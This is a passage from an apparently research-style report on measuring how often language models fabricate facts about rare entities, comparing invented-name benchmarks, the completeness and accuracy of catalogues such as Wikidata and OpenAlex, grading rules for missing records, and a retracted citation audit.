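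Jung and Gonen conclude that invented names can serve as a proxy for rare ones, but a correlation shows only that two rates rise and fall together. If every model abstained exactly half as often on rare names as on invented ones, the correlation would be perfect, but a test with invented names would overstate the abstention rate on rare ones by a factor of two. The comparison also covers only abstention. Invented names can't be used to measure how often attempted answers about rare entities are right, because every attempted answer about an invented entity is false.

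*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) found that models fabricate at different rates for invented and rare real entities. Its main benchmark has 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, but this finding comes from a separate experiment with 350 short questions. The experiment compared invented artworks and papers with "niche" real ones, meaning works by lesser-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Each of these four groups had 50 questions, and the other 150 questions concerned obscure or invented details of geography, history and science.

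The questions about real and invented works used the same templates, such as who wrote a paper or what medium an artist used. One real paper, with six citations, was about the blood plasma of people who had recovered from COVID-19, and one invented paper was titled "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials". For both art and research, the models abstained more often on the invented works and fabricated more often about the niche real ones. Fan and colleagues call the gap "pronounced". With 50 questions in a group, chance can shift a rate by up to about 14 percentage points either way, so a small gap would not have been good evidence of a real difference.

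They suggest that niche works fall into a "dangerous middle zone". The model can identify an invented work as unfamiliar because such a work leaves no consistent trace in the training text. A niche work leaves some trace, so the model may recognise it without having learned the answer, and a guess has some chance of being right. GPT-4o's answer about Hackergame fits this description.

### Why the two studies differ

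The results are compatible. Models that abstain more than other models on invented names may also abstain more on rare ones, even if every model abstains less on rare names than on invented ones. But the studies differ in ways that could affect the size of this gap between rare and invented names.

Most models in the PhantomBench comparison were small, while the HalluHard experiment included larger ones such as GPT-5.2. A small model may have stored nothing about a name that appears 15 times in Dolma, in which case the name is no different from an invented one for that model. A larger model is more likely to have stored something about it. If so, invented names would be a better substitute for rare ones when testing small models than when testing large ones. Neither study tested this directly.

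Partial familiarity may matter too. PhantomBench builds its names from real parts. For example, "Delta Air train crash" includes a real airline. This could put some invented names in the middle zone with the rare ones and narrow the gap between the two groups.

How natural the names sound could have the opposite effect. Some PhantomBench entities, such as "Hama Battle of Fort" and "You Are My Heart Places", read like mistakes. Two people rated 60 invented entities and 12 rare real ones from 1 to 5. The invented names scored 3.7 for plausibility and 2.6 for specificity, against 4.3 and 3.6 for the real ones. Only the difference in specificity was statistically significant, but with only 12 real names, a true difference in plausibility could easily go undetected. Invented terms scored about as well as real ones, though the raters hardly agreed on which terms were plausible.

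Jung and Gonen also found that models fabricated somewhat more often about names that looked more plausible, with correlations of about 0.2. Tests that use awkward names therefore slightly underestimate how often models fabricate facts about natural ones.

The choice of questions may matter most. Someone can recognise an obscure paper without knowing its DOI, the identifier that Fan and colleagues asked for in one of their templates. One HalluLens test covers such details with 5,000 questions that a language model writes from good-quality Wikipedia articles. For example, one question asks what rank the film *Honeyland* received in a survey of critics. The subjects range from obscure to well known, but many of the details are probably rare. The next table compares four models tested on both these questions and PhantomBench. The fabrication rates for real subjects are calculated from the published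 refusal and error rates.

| Model | Fabricated about invented names, of all questions | Fabricated about real subjects, of all questions | Refused questions about real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 8% | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9% | 73% | 14% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17% | 59% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 34% | 75% | 8% |

Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 look almost equally careful with invented names. With real subjects, Qwen fabricated about nine times as often. Llama's rates were low, but it also refused most questions that it should have been able to answer. The two tests used different questions and judges, and HalluLens also counted unverifiable answers as false, so the exact figures are not comparable. But a gap as large as Qwen's is hard to explain by these differences. A model can be good at detecting unfamiliar names and still guess freely at details of things it recognises.

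### Does a missing name mean a missing thing?

A name that never appears in a corpus can still refer to something real, as with most of the papers that Zhong and colleagues searched for. An invented name is less likely to, because it starts as a random combination of parts. But 28% of the PhantomBench candidates appeared in Dolma, 3,402 of them exactly once. A somewhat smaller corpus would have missed many of these, and a larger one would probably contain some of the names that passed the filter. Dolma's text also ends in 2023, so it cannot contain newer names.

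Jung and Gonen ran two further checks on their subset of 2,260 names. Gemini, with access to Google Search, classified 104 of them (4.6%) as real. Gemini also generated variants of each name with the same meaning, and 156 names (6.9%) had at least one variant in Dolma. The 6.9% figure is probably too high, because 13 of the 42 names the researchers checked by hand had a variant that meant something else.

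Removing either group changed no fabrication rate by more than 1.7 percentage points. A small change was expected, since removing 5% or 7% of the questions can hardly change a rate by more than a few points. The averages therefore seem sound, but a tester who wants to cite a single answer as a fabrication still has to check that name.

Invented names can also resemble the names of real things. BeQu lists the "International Airport of Andorra" as non-existent because Andorra has no airport, but an airport across the border in Spain has Andorra in its name. A model that described that airport would have misread the question rather than invented an airport. BeQu also lists the "iPhone 19 Pro", which Apple may yet release. In PhantomBench, models sometimes corrected a name without saying so, for example describing a "constant flow element" when asked about a "constantflow element". Jung and Gonen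 estimate that counting such corrections as abstentions when the corrected name appears in Dolma would lower the overall rate by less than half a point.

### Invented names as a control

Even with perfect invented names, this method cannot detect wrong details about real things, which may be the more common kind of error. In the main HalluHard benchmark, models had to cite sources for their claims, and an automated judge looked up the sources. When GPT-5.2 answered research questions with reasoning and web search on, it got the reference itself wrong in 6% of claims, and the source did not fully support the claim in 52%. At least 45% of its claims therefore cited a real source that did not fully support them.

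Web search may widen the difference between invented and rare entities. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with search often abstain on invented names, probably because the search finds nothing. A search for a rare real entity may return a few pages, which can lead the chatbot to answer without enough information to be correct.

Invented names are more useful as a control within a test of real entities. A model has nothing to recall about an invented entity, so its fabrication rate shows how readily it guesses under a given prompt. In the authorship study by Zhong and colleagues, for example, adding a few hundred invented titles would show how often the models name authors for nonexistent papers under the same prompt. If they did so for nearly all of the titles, the prompt could account for much of the fabrication about obscure papers. If they mostly declined, partial familiarity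 with the real papers would be a more likely cause.

A test with invented names also needs well-known real entities, to identify models that refuse most questions, as Llama 3.1 8B does. Measuring the fabrication rate itself still requires questions about real rare entities and a reliable record of the truth for grading the answers.

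## How complete and accurate are catalogue records on rare entities?

A catalogue's coverage is incomplete if it omits an entity, which prevents testers from drawing questions about it, or if it lists the entity without the attribute that a question concerns. Its accuracy suffers if it gives a wrong value, or one that fits only one of several things with the same name. Testers may then count a true answer as a fabrication.

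### Estimating how much is missing

Coverage is the share of true facts of a given kind that a catalogue contains. It is hard to measure because there is usually no full list of them, and for some kinds of fact no such list could exist. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Albert Einstein's hobbies. He played the violin, but it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should count. Coverage only makes sense for well-defined sets, such as the member states of the United Nations.

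The simplest way to check a catalogue is to compare it with a second source. In *Non-Parametric Class Completeness Estimators for Collaborative Knowledge Graphs*, Luggen, Difallah and colleagues (2019) looked up outside totals for eight Wikidata classes, using data from 2018.

| Class | Found in Wikidata | Outside total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipalities of the Czech Republic | 6,256 | 6,258 | almost 100% |
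| Paintings by Vincent van Gogh | 848 | 864 | 98% |
| Skyscrapers | 4,222 | 4,669 | 90% |
| Volcanoes | 1,273 | 1,500 | 85% |
| Hospitals | 10,215 | 12,090 | 84% |
| Video game consoles | 144 | 184 | 78% |
| Cathedrals in Mexico | 63 | 93 | 68% |
| Mountains | 444,222 | 1,000,809 | 44% |

These figures are old, and some of the outside totals are doubtful. The volcano total comes from a US Geological Survey page about active volcanoes, so if Wikidata's 1,273 include extinct ones, its coverage of active volcanoes is below 85%. Luggen and colleagues themselves call the mountain total "rather suggestive". Comparing totals also doesn't show whether the two sources list the same things, which would require matching their entries one by one.

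A tester can find missing attributes by checking for facts that every entity of a type should have. Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, examined the entries of more than six million people and found that only 38% stated a citizenship. Nearly everyone alive today is a citizen of some country, so many of the other entries must be incomplete, although the idea of citizenship fits some historical figures badly.

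A looser version of this method compares an entry with others of its type. Most winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics hold academic degrees, so a winner's entry that names no university is probably incomplete. This works poorly if all entries of that type are sparse, because each one then looks normal. It also misses lists that are only partly filled in. In an example database by Razniewski and colleagues, Marie Curie's entry records her Polish citizenship but not her Russian or French one, so a check for whether citizenship is recorded would find nothing wrong.

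### Capture-recapture

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate animal populations, can also estimate how complete a catalogue is. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and estimate the total from the share of a later catch that is marked. With two catalogues, the entries found in both correspond to the marked animals. Suppose one catalogue has 300 composers from some region, another has 200, and 120 are in both. The first catalogue contains 60% of the composers in the second, so it should contain about 60% of all composers from the region, which would make 500 in total. This assumes that the two lists are independent. If both are more likely to include famous composers, they will overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate of the total will be too low.

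The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, needs only a single series of observations. It uses the number of entities that turned up exactly once and exactly twice. Suppose researchers have observed 900 entities, of which 200 turned up once and 100 turned up twice. Then

unseen entities ≈ (seen once)² ÷ (2 × seen twice) = 200² ÷ (2 × 100) = 200

This implies about 1,100 entities in all, of which the researchers have seen 900, or 82%.

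The formula relies on the fact that, when entities are equally likely to turn up in a random sample, the ratio of unseen entities to those seen once is about half the ratio of those seen once to those seen twice. Here twice as many entities turned up once as turned up twice, so the second ratio is two and the first should be about one. There should therefore be about as many unseen entities as entities seen once.

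*Determining Window Sizes using Species Estimation for Accurate Process Mining over Streams* (2025) uses the formula to judge whether a sample is large enough. It notes that the estimate is unbiased if all undetected entities are equally likely to turn up, and is otherwise a lower bound. Some obscure entities are far more obscure than others, so the true total in the example is probably above 1,100 and the coverage below 82%.

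This coverage differs from the Good-Turing estimate of missing mass, which concerns mentions rather than entities. If the 900 entities were mentioned 5,000 times in total, the Good-Turing estimate would be 200 out of 5,000, or 4%. Only one new mention in 25 would then be of an unseen entity, although at least 18% of the entities are missing. A catalogue can therefore seem almost complete to its daily users and still lack a large share of the rare entities.

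Luggen and colleagues applied several related estimators to Wikidata by treating its edits as sightings. For each month, they noted which members of a class the edits mentioned. A class looked complete if the estimated total was almost the same as the number already recorded, and incomplete if it was more than 10% higher. Mass imports pushed the estimate too high because they add many entities that have turned up only once. The estimator that worked best with these imports limits how many such entities count.

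The communes of France, the townships of Indiana and the villages of Burkina Faso were among the classes that looked complete, while waterfalls, mountain ranges and local museums looked incomplete. Most villages in Burkina Faso are little known abroad, so obscure entities are not always poorly covered. Villages are probably better covered because governments keep lists of them that someone can import, whereas nobody keeps an official list of waterfalls.

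However, these estimates can be badly wrong. Two of the estimators put the number of Mexican cathedrals within 2% of the number recorded, although about a third were missing. For mountains, even the highest estimate was only about 45% above the recorded number, while the outside total was 125% above it. Edits give little information about entities that no editor has touched. Luggen and colleagues counted cathedrals entered under another class as missing, so some of the missing ones may have been in Wikidata. A tester who searched by class would miss them too.

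### Which entities and facts are missing

Some gaps are deliberate. Wikidata's notability rules generally require that a topic has a page on a sister project such as Wikipedia, or that serious public sources describe it, so a local musician nobody has written about is out of scope. Other gaps arise because the sources are incomplete or exist only on paper, or because no volunteer has had time to enter them.

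Wikidata covers some groups more fully than others. Kronk found that women make up 28.7% of the people in Wikidata whose gender is stated. Western Europe and North America account for about 53% of the citizenship statements, far more than their share of the world's population. Descriptions in languages other than English cover 18.2% of the entries. Wikidata uses these short descriptions to tell namesakes apart, so a tester working in a language other than English will often have less help doing so.

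Such figures do not prove that Wikidata leaves out women or Africans who meet its rules, because its sources may have covered fewer of them. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a systematic review of gaps in Wikidata, cites research that found Wikidata reflects "real-world gender diversity" while Wikipedia amplifies the imbalance. The review also cites a study in which white people made up 37% of the people in Wikidata but 84% of the scientists. Ethnic shares are hard to establish because fewer than 1.2% of the entries in Kronk's audit stated an ethnicity.

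A sample drawn from Wikidata has these same imbalances. A fabrication rate for "rare people" will mostly reflect fabrications about obscure people from well-documented countries, and models may do worse on those from elsewhere.

OpenAlex has very broad coverage of scholarly works, but its records are often incomplete. It listed 271.3 million works in November 2025, according to the review *OpenAlex* (Borrego and Urbano, 2025). *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (Lovakov and Sterligov, 2026) found that OpenAlex generally had more publications from leading journals than its commercial rival Scopus, but that affiliations were sometimes missing. Borrego and Urbano cite an earlier study in which more than 60% of OpenAlex records lacked some or all information about the authors' institutions, especially for older works and in the social sciences and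 humanities. In another study they cite, OpenAlex had 586 million references for 16.8 million recent publications, about a fifth fewer than the commercial database Web of Science had for the same publications.

### Errors in Wikidata's long tail

Li made the most detailed check of obscure Wikidata records, auditing the questions drawn from Wikidata in the three hardest tiers of the *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. About 12% of them used an ambiguous name. One asked what year Putnam was founded, a name that could mean a town in Connecticut or a county in Florida. The problem was the question's wording, since Wikidata's record of the town was correct.

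Li also sampled new candidates about a wider variety of facts and compared the recorded answers with Wikipedia and primary sources. By Li's account, 33 to 46% of the varied candidates at the obscure end failed this check, which made them unfit for use. The published counts for the four mixed batches show slightly lower failure rates of 28 to 38%, with 36 failures in 108 checks overall, or a third.

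The table gives Li's pass rates for different kinds of fact. Li made only about 120 checks in all, so some of these rates are based on just a few cases.

| Fact | Passed the check | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| What a river flows into | 100% | None found |
| Founding year | about 95% | Li's program picked the wrong date |
| Country of a cape, island, lake or mountain | 75–100% | Several countries claim the territory |
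| Director of a film | 67–100% | Several films share the title |
| Founder of an organisation | 75% | The record names another organisation |
| Sculptor | about 70% | The record names the bronze foundry |
| Painter | about 70% | Almost every title fits several paintings |
| Screenwriter | 50% | The record names the author of the story |
| Company headquarters | 25% | The company has moved |

Wikidata listed the creator of Alberto Giacometti's sculpture *L'Homme qui marche I* as Susse Frères, the foundry that cast it in bronze. The error is understandable, but an automatic grader using this record would have counted a model's correct answer, "Giacometti", as a fabrication.

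The failure rate does not measure how much of Wikidata's long tail is wrong. Some candidates failed because of ambiguous names or disputed borders, or because the record listed only one of several founders. Li's way of choosing questions also concentrated errors in the obscure tiers. Those tiers contain questions that most models get wrong, and a question with a wrong recorded answer looks very hard because models that answer it correctly are marked wrong.

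If 20 of 1,000 records are wrong, and models fail all 20 questions based on them but only 10% of the other 980, they fail 118 questions in total. Of those 118, 20 (17%) have wrong recorded answers, although only 2% of all the records are wrong. Li's results fit this pattern. When Li corrected the recorded answers to questions in the hardest tier, all of those questions moved down to the fifth tier, because models had been answering them correctly. Any benchmark that keeps only the questions models fail will collect wrong records in the same way.

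Li fixed ambiguous names by adding a distinguishing attribute from elsewhere in the record, such as the country or the year. One question now asks who painted the 1522 painting *The Virgin of Carmel*. Li rewrote 64 questions this way, corrected four answers and replaced 51 questions. The extra detail also helps the model, and about 30% of the candidates for the hardest tier became easy enough for the fifth tier. Testers who add such details should therefore measure the difficulty again.

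After the repair, an automatic check still found 29 Wikidata questions that used a name shared by several things of the same type. Li dropped these and 60 other doubtful questions, mostly about researchers, and the estimates of the leading models' sizes changed by less than 5%. Some ambiguity therefore does little harm to a benchmark's overall results, but it is a serious problem for anyone citing a single answer as a fabrication.

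### Merged and split researchers in OpenAlex

Scholarly catalogues have particular difficulty identifying people, because most papers give only the authors' names. OpenAlex uses machine learning to decide which papers are by the same person. Its documentation page *Disambiguation* lists six signals: the name, co-authors, institutions, topics, citations and, where available, an ORCID, an identifier that researchers register for themselves. For example, if a short and a long version of a name appear on papers about the same unusual subject from the same university, OpenAlex treats them as one person. According to the page, the system sometimes merges different people into one profile and sometimes splits one person across several.

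Merged profiles can be enormous. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) mentions an OpenAlex profile for "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications, more than one a day for 50 years. In an audit of 20 researchers, Li found the same error for Xinming Wang as for Yan Jiao, with about 45,000 citations that belonged to a namesake.

Li could find no computer scientist for 16 of the names in the hardest tier. OpenAlex's profiles under those names belonged to people in other fields, such as a chemist, a virologist and a radiologist. Li replaced the names with those of real computer scientists. The later automatic check flagged another 59 of the 345 questions about researchers (17%) because someone at a different institution had the same name and at least 100 citations.

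Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, measured both kinds of error on a much larger scale by comparing OpenAlex and a rival, Dimensions, with the publication records of 30 large research institutions. At these institutions, researchers or their colleagues confirm which papers are theirs.

| Measure | OpenAlex | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed publications that the institution confirmed | 50.4% | 69.6% |
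| Researchers split across several profiles | 35.1% | 19.6% |
| Profiles linked to more than 40 institutions | 137,947 | 4,166 |

Porter works for Digital Science, the company that makes Dimensions. The institutions' record-keeping software can also use Dimensions as a source of candidate papers, while OpenAlex is not among its documented sources. This may have favoured Dimensions in the first comparison. An unconfirmed paper may also be correctly attributed but not yet recorded by the institution. However, the number of profiles with more than 40 institutions does not depend on the institutions' records, and hardly anyone works at 40 institutions in one career.

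Researchers without this conflict of interest report the same kinds of error. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked 900 Chinese and 900 American scholars and found multiple OpenAlex profiles for 87 of the Chinese scholars and 54 of the Americans. Borrego and Urbano found the papers of Claudia Goldin, the 2023 Nobel laureate in economics, spread over three profiles. Their own profiles listed eight and eleven incorrect past institutions.

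Split profiles can make well-known researchers look obscure, so a tester who samples profiles with few papers or citations will pick some well-known researchers by mistake. According to Porter, 56.3% of the OpenAlex author profiles linked to journal articles have only one publication, compared with 16.7% in Dimensions. Many of these single-publication profiles belong to people who published once, but others are fragments of longer careers. Merging different people's profiles makes an obscure researcher look famous.

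Merged names can also cause grading errors. OpenAlex warns developers that the alternative names on a profile sometimes include the names of unrelated people. A grader that accepts every listed alias could mark a fabricated name as correct.

### What each catalogue promises

How far a tester can rely on a record depends on who supplied it and what the catalogue sets out to cover.

| Catalogue | Who supplies the records | What it sets out to cover | Main risk for a test |
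|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata | Volunteers and their programs | Notable things of every kind | Gaps, outdated values, shared names |
| Crossref | Publishers | Works that publishers register with it | Errors in what publishers send |
| OpenAlex | Programs that combine Crossref with many other sources | Research works, their authors and institutions | Merged or split people, wrong institutions |
| MusicBrainz | Volunteers | Artists and recordings, famous or not | Obscure entries that nobody has reviewed |
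| Open Library | Libraries and volunteers | Every published book | Duplicate authors and editions |
| Catalogue of Life | Specialists in each group of species | All species that scientists have described | Names that specialists have since revised |
| PyPI | The developers of each package | Packages that people can install from it | Deleted packages, unchecked descriptions |

A software registry lists every package that can be downloaded from it. PyPI, for example, is the default source for Python's standard package installer. If a model tells a user to install a package from PyPI and no such package exists, the claim is false on that date. The date matters because a developer can delete a package, or register the invented name later. The registry is also authoritative only about whether a package exists. Developers write their own package descriptions, and nobody checks them for accuracy.

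Crossref comes close to this for the identifiers it issues, because a publisher has to deposit a record to register one. But many older and local publications have no such identifier, and other agencies issue identifiers too. Borrego and Urbano note that Crossref does not clean the data it receives. They cite a study of three journals from one publisher that found at least 9% of the references deposited with Crossref did not appear in the articles.

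OpenAlex's *How it's built* distinguishes its own identifiers, which involve "judgment calls about fuzzy real-world boundaries", from those that refer to things other bodies have already defined. OpenAlex's author profiles involve such judgment calls, so they are less dependable than an identifier that a publisher registered for an article.

The specialised catalogues can be better sources for rare entities than Wikidata, because they don't require their subjects to be notable. MusicBrainz can list a band that released one cassette, and the Catalogue of Life includes beetles that only a few specialists have studied. But few people are interested in such entries, so errors can easily go unnoticed. Even a complete list of described species would leave out the many that scientists have not yet described.

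### Which relations are safe to grade

Even a few errors in a catalogue limit how low a fabrication rate a test can measure. If 5% of the recorded answers are wrong, a model that answers half of the questions correctly and declines the rest will still appear to fabricate on about 2.5% of all questions. Gemini 4 Argon's rate on *AA-Omniscience* was about 2%, so a test with this many wrong records could not measure a rate that low without manual checks.

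The safest relations have a single, unchanging value and mean the same thing to cataloguers as to the people who answer the question. One example is what a river flows into, which had the best pass rate in Li's audit. The country of a mountain or lake is also safe if no other country claims the territory.

Founding years are nearly as good, but the question has to specify the event. For the George Eastman Museum, Li's program had stored 1905, the year of the building, while Wikidata correctly gave 1947, the year the museum was founded.

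Questions about who wrote a particular paper are safe as long as the grader uses the names printed on the paper instead of the catalogue's author profiles, because merged and split profiles then do no harm. The catalogue's author count can still be wrong. In a set of works checked by hand for *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025), OpenAlex had the right number for 53.7% and Web of Science for 33.2%. These percentages are low because the study focused on discrepancies between the two databases. Questions about which papers a particular person wrote are much riskier because the answers depend entirely on the profiles.

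Zhao and Chen found that OpenAlex's publication year differed from that of Clarivate, the company behind Web of Science, for 162 of 463 papers, and judged Clarivate's to be correct. Many papers appear online in one year and in print the next, but OpenAlex stores only one year, so a fair grader would accept either the online or the print year.

Company headquarters, screenwriters and researchers' institutions are unsafe to grade automatically, because the records are often outdated or list the wrong role or place. Asking who painted an obscure work is a poor choice, because many paintings share titles such as *Madonna and Child*. Facts that can have several values, such as citizenships and awards, are safe only for confirming an answer, because a correct value may be missing from the catalogue.

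## When does a missing record mean that a claim is false?

If a model credits a famous band with an album that no catalogue lists, the album probably doesn't exist. But catalogues may have missed a real album by a band that only sold a few cassettes in one town. The tester therefore needs a rule for deciding when a missing record means that a claim is false.

### Three rules for missing facts

Suppose a little-known musician was born in Leeds in 1961 and released five albums. A catalogue records the birthplace and three of the albums, but no birth year. A model answers that the musician was born in York in 1961, and lists the five albums plus a sixth that it invented. The table shows how three rules would grade the claims that the catalogue does not confirm.

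| Rule | Born in York (false) | Born in 1961 (true) | Two unlisted albums (true) | Sixth album (false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | False | False | False | False |
| Open-world | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Local closed-world | False | Unknown | False | False |

The closed-world assumption catches both fabrications but also rejects three true claims. In *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs*, Nickel, Murphy and colleagues (2015) give the example of a catalogue with no link between the actor Leonard Nimoy and *Star Wars*. The rule correctly implies that he was not in the film. But some catalogues list only a film's main actors, so the same reasoning would wrongly exclude someone with a small part. The rule works best for facts that a catalogue is unlikely to omit. For example, *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* (2016) notes that a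 person not listed as president of any country is most likely not one.

Under the open-world assumption, a tester treats a claim that is missing from the database as unknown, so they never mark a true claim as false. But they can't identify a fabrication with this assumption alone. Even when the database lists a person's correct birthplace, a claim that gives a wrong one counts as unknown until the tester adds the rule that a person has only one birthplace.

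The local closed-world assumption treats some parts of a catalogue as complete and leaves the rest open. In a common version, a catalogue that has at least one value for an entity and a relation is assumed to have all of them. This works for birthplaces, since each person has only one. It fails for albums, because a catalogue that lists three may be missing others. The rule would then count a real but unlisted album as false, whereas it would leave the question open if the catalogue listed no albums. Awards cause the same problem when a catalogue includes a national prize but omits local ones. *Predicting Completeness in Knowledge Bases* also defines a stricter version, which treats a list as complete only if it has more than a set number of values. With a threshold of two, the musician's three albums would still be treated as complete.

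A tester can decide which relations to treat as complete. *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) describes the local closed-world assumption, which applies the closed-world rule to some relations and the open-world rule to all others. A tester could then count a claimed birthplace or birth year as false if the database doesn't list it, but leave an unlisted album or award undecided. The comparison still has to allow for different levels of detail, since "born in England" does not conflict with "born in Leeds".

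Treating a relation as closed does not help when the database has no value for it. Nickel and colleagues report that Freebase, a large open database that Google later shut down, had no birthplace for 71% of the people in it. A test of birthplaces would have to leave these people out, and many of them were probably among the more obscure.

### Bounds on the fabrication rate

A contradicted claim conflicts with a value in the catalogue, as the York birthplace does. An unmatched claim has no corresponding record, so it may be true or fabricated. If the catalogue's records are correct, every contradicted claim is a fabrication, and the true fabrication rate lies between the contradicted share and the sum of the contradicted and unmatched shares.

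The BeQu benchmark makes it possible to calculate both bounds, because its judge labels unmatched claims "neutral". The table uses Giordano and Razniewski's results for four of their 20 models.

| Model | Contradicted (lower bound) | Unmatched | Both together (upper bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8% | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.4% | 30.5% | 44.9% |
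| Gemma 3 4B | 18.1% | 54.3% | 72.4% |

Assuming the judge's labels are right, GPT-5.4 fabricated less often than Gemma 3 4B, even if all of GPT-5.4's unmatched claims were false and all of Gemma's unmatched claims were true. The ranges for Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 overlap, so the bounds alone cannot show which fabricated more often.

Some of the unmatched claims were true. For example, one model placed Derozio Memorial College in Rajarhat, which is part of Kolkata. The judge labelled this claim neutral because the passages it was given mentioned only Kolkata.

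The bounds move apart as entities become rarer. A catalogue with fewer facts about an entity can confirm fewer true claims, which raises the upper bound, and contradict fewer false ones, which lowers the lower bound. For an entity with an empty record, the fabrication rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

### How gaps in a catalogue can look like fabrication

A catalogue can confirm some kinds of claim, such as those about albums, but cannot contradict them. A tester who applies the closed-world rule will therefore report the share of unmatched claims as the fabrication rate.

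Let f be the true fabrication rate and m the share of true claims that the catalogue lacks. The unmatched claims include all the fabrications, plus the true claims that are missing from the catalogue:

unmatched share = f + (1 − f) × m

Suppose that a model makes 1,000 claims about popular musicians and 1,000 about rare ones, and that 5% of each group are fabrications. Suppose also that the catalogue lacks 2% of the true claims about the popular musicians and 20% of those about the rare ones.

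| | Popular | Rare |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated claims | 50 | 50 |
| True claims missing from the catalogue | 19 | 190 |
| Unmatched claims | 69 | 240 |
| Unmatched share | 6.9% | 24% |

The measured rate would rise from 6.9% to 24% solely because of the catalogue's coverage, even though the model fabricates equally often in both groups.

Gaps in the reference source could also explain some of the evidence that models fabricate more about rare entities. In the test by Braslavski and colleagues, Wikipedia articles did not support 26% of GPT-5's claims about popular rivers and 50% of its claims about obscure ones. Suppose that GPT-5 fabricated 26% of its claims about both groups, and that the articles on popular rivers contained all of its true claims. The unsupported share for obscure rivers would reach 50% if their articles lacked 32% of its true claims. Many of those articles are short,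 so this is possible. Such gaps do not affect studies that graded answers to questions with a recorded answer, such as who wrote a particular paper.

A tester who knows m can solve the equation for the fabrication rate:

f = (unmatched share − m) ÷ (1 − m)

For the rare musicians, this gives (24 − 20) ÷ 80, or 5%, which is correct. But if the tester assumes that m is 15%, the estimate roughly doubles to 9 ÷ 85, or 10.6%, and if the tester assumes 25%, it falls below zero. A one-point error in m changes the estimate by about one point for both popular and rare musicians. The problem is worse for rare ones because their m is larger and harder to measure. As the last section showed, coverage estimates for obscure things can be wrong by tens of points.

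The relevant m, the share of true claims missing from the catalogue, also depends on which true claims the model makes. Models tend to recall facts that many texts mention, and volunteers are more likely to have entered those facts in a catalogue. The catalogue therefore probably lacks a smaller share of the model's true claims than of all true facts. A tester who used the share for all true facts would overcorrect for missing records and underestimate fabrication.

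Checking a random sample of the unmatched claims by hand avoids the need to estimate m. In the example, 50 of the 240 unmatched claims about rare musicians, or 21%, are fabrications. With a sample of 100 unmatched claims from a larger test, estimates of that share would typically fall between 13% and 29%, and estimates of the fabrication rate between 3% and 7%. The checker needs better sources than the catalogue, and these may not exist for the rarest entities.

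The formula also assumes that every fabrication goes unmatched. If some match a real record by accident, the unmatched share is lower. Suppose a fifth of the fabrications about popular musicians match by accident, perhaps because a namesake released an album with the same title. The unmatched share is then 5.9%, and the formula gives a fabrication rate of 4% instead of 5%.

### A citation audit that fell from 17% to 0.14%

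Audits of references in published papers show how large these errors can be. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced to any work, and interpreted this as a sign of widespread fabrication. In November, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) withdrew the claim and reported a rate of 0.14% for the same papers.

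The original program often lost the spaces between words when it extracted references from PDF files. Its search pattern for DOIs then ran on into the next word, so it looked up DOIs that didn't exist. Of the 154 citations it labelled as broken links, 116 had extra text attached to the DOI and 33 had a DOI that was cut short. Missing spaces also prevented real titles from matching. Of the 939 supposed phantoms, 208 had no counterpart in any reference list and seem to have been fragments of tables, captions and broken lines.

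The program also extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers, which contained a third of all the references. The averages per paper counted these 16 as having no phantoms, and İlter could not reproduce those averages from the saved data. Finally, the January version presented the flat trend over a stated 16 months as evidence that the rate had stabilised, but the papers covered about four and a half months.

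None of the 939 citations that made up the 17.0% turned out to be fabricated. The figure was closer to an upper bound, although the January version had argued that it was a lower bound.

For the new audit, İlter took the references from the authors' source files, which avoided the problems with PDFs, and searched for each one by identifier and title. A reference with no match counted as "not found" only if every search had run without error. Otherwise it counted as "not checked". The program verified 8,645 of the 9,012 references that remained after web pages, software and unchecked references were excluded. İlter reviewed 326 uncertain cases by hand. Most were real works or web pages, and 13 were fabrications.

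The program alone would have given a poor estimate even with clean data. Its two suspicious categories, "not found" and "identifier mismatch", contained 49 references (0.54%) but only five of the 13 fabrications. The other eight partly matched a real work.

İlter calls nine of the 13 "chimeric" because each combines parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One cites Self-Refine, a real paper from 2023, with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. It also gives the real paper's correct identifier, so a check that only looked up the identifier would have accepted it. Another of the nine has the same fault. These references break the assumption that a fabrication never matches a real record, and comparing authors did not solve the problem. The program flagged only two of the nine for having the wrong authors, mainly because the altered titles no longer led to the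 real works.

The 0.14% figure is much more credible than 17.0%, but it is not precise. İlter gives a range of 0.08% to 0.25%, calculated as if the references were independent. But 11 of the 13 fabrications came from two papers, so the real uncertainty is larger. No second person checked the verdicts either.

Ready-made reference checkers make similar mistakes. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five of them on 71 sound references and 33 that were invented or had serious errors. Each tool wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the sound references, an m of 28% to 75%. One tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. At that rate, in a list of 1,000 references with four fabrications, it would flag about 500 real works along with the four. The test was small and some tools handled its file formats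 badly, but the results show why a flag can't count as a fabrication.

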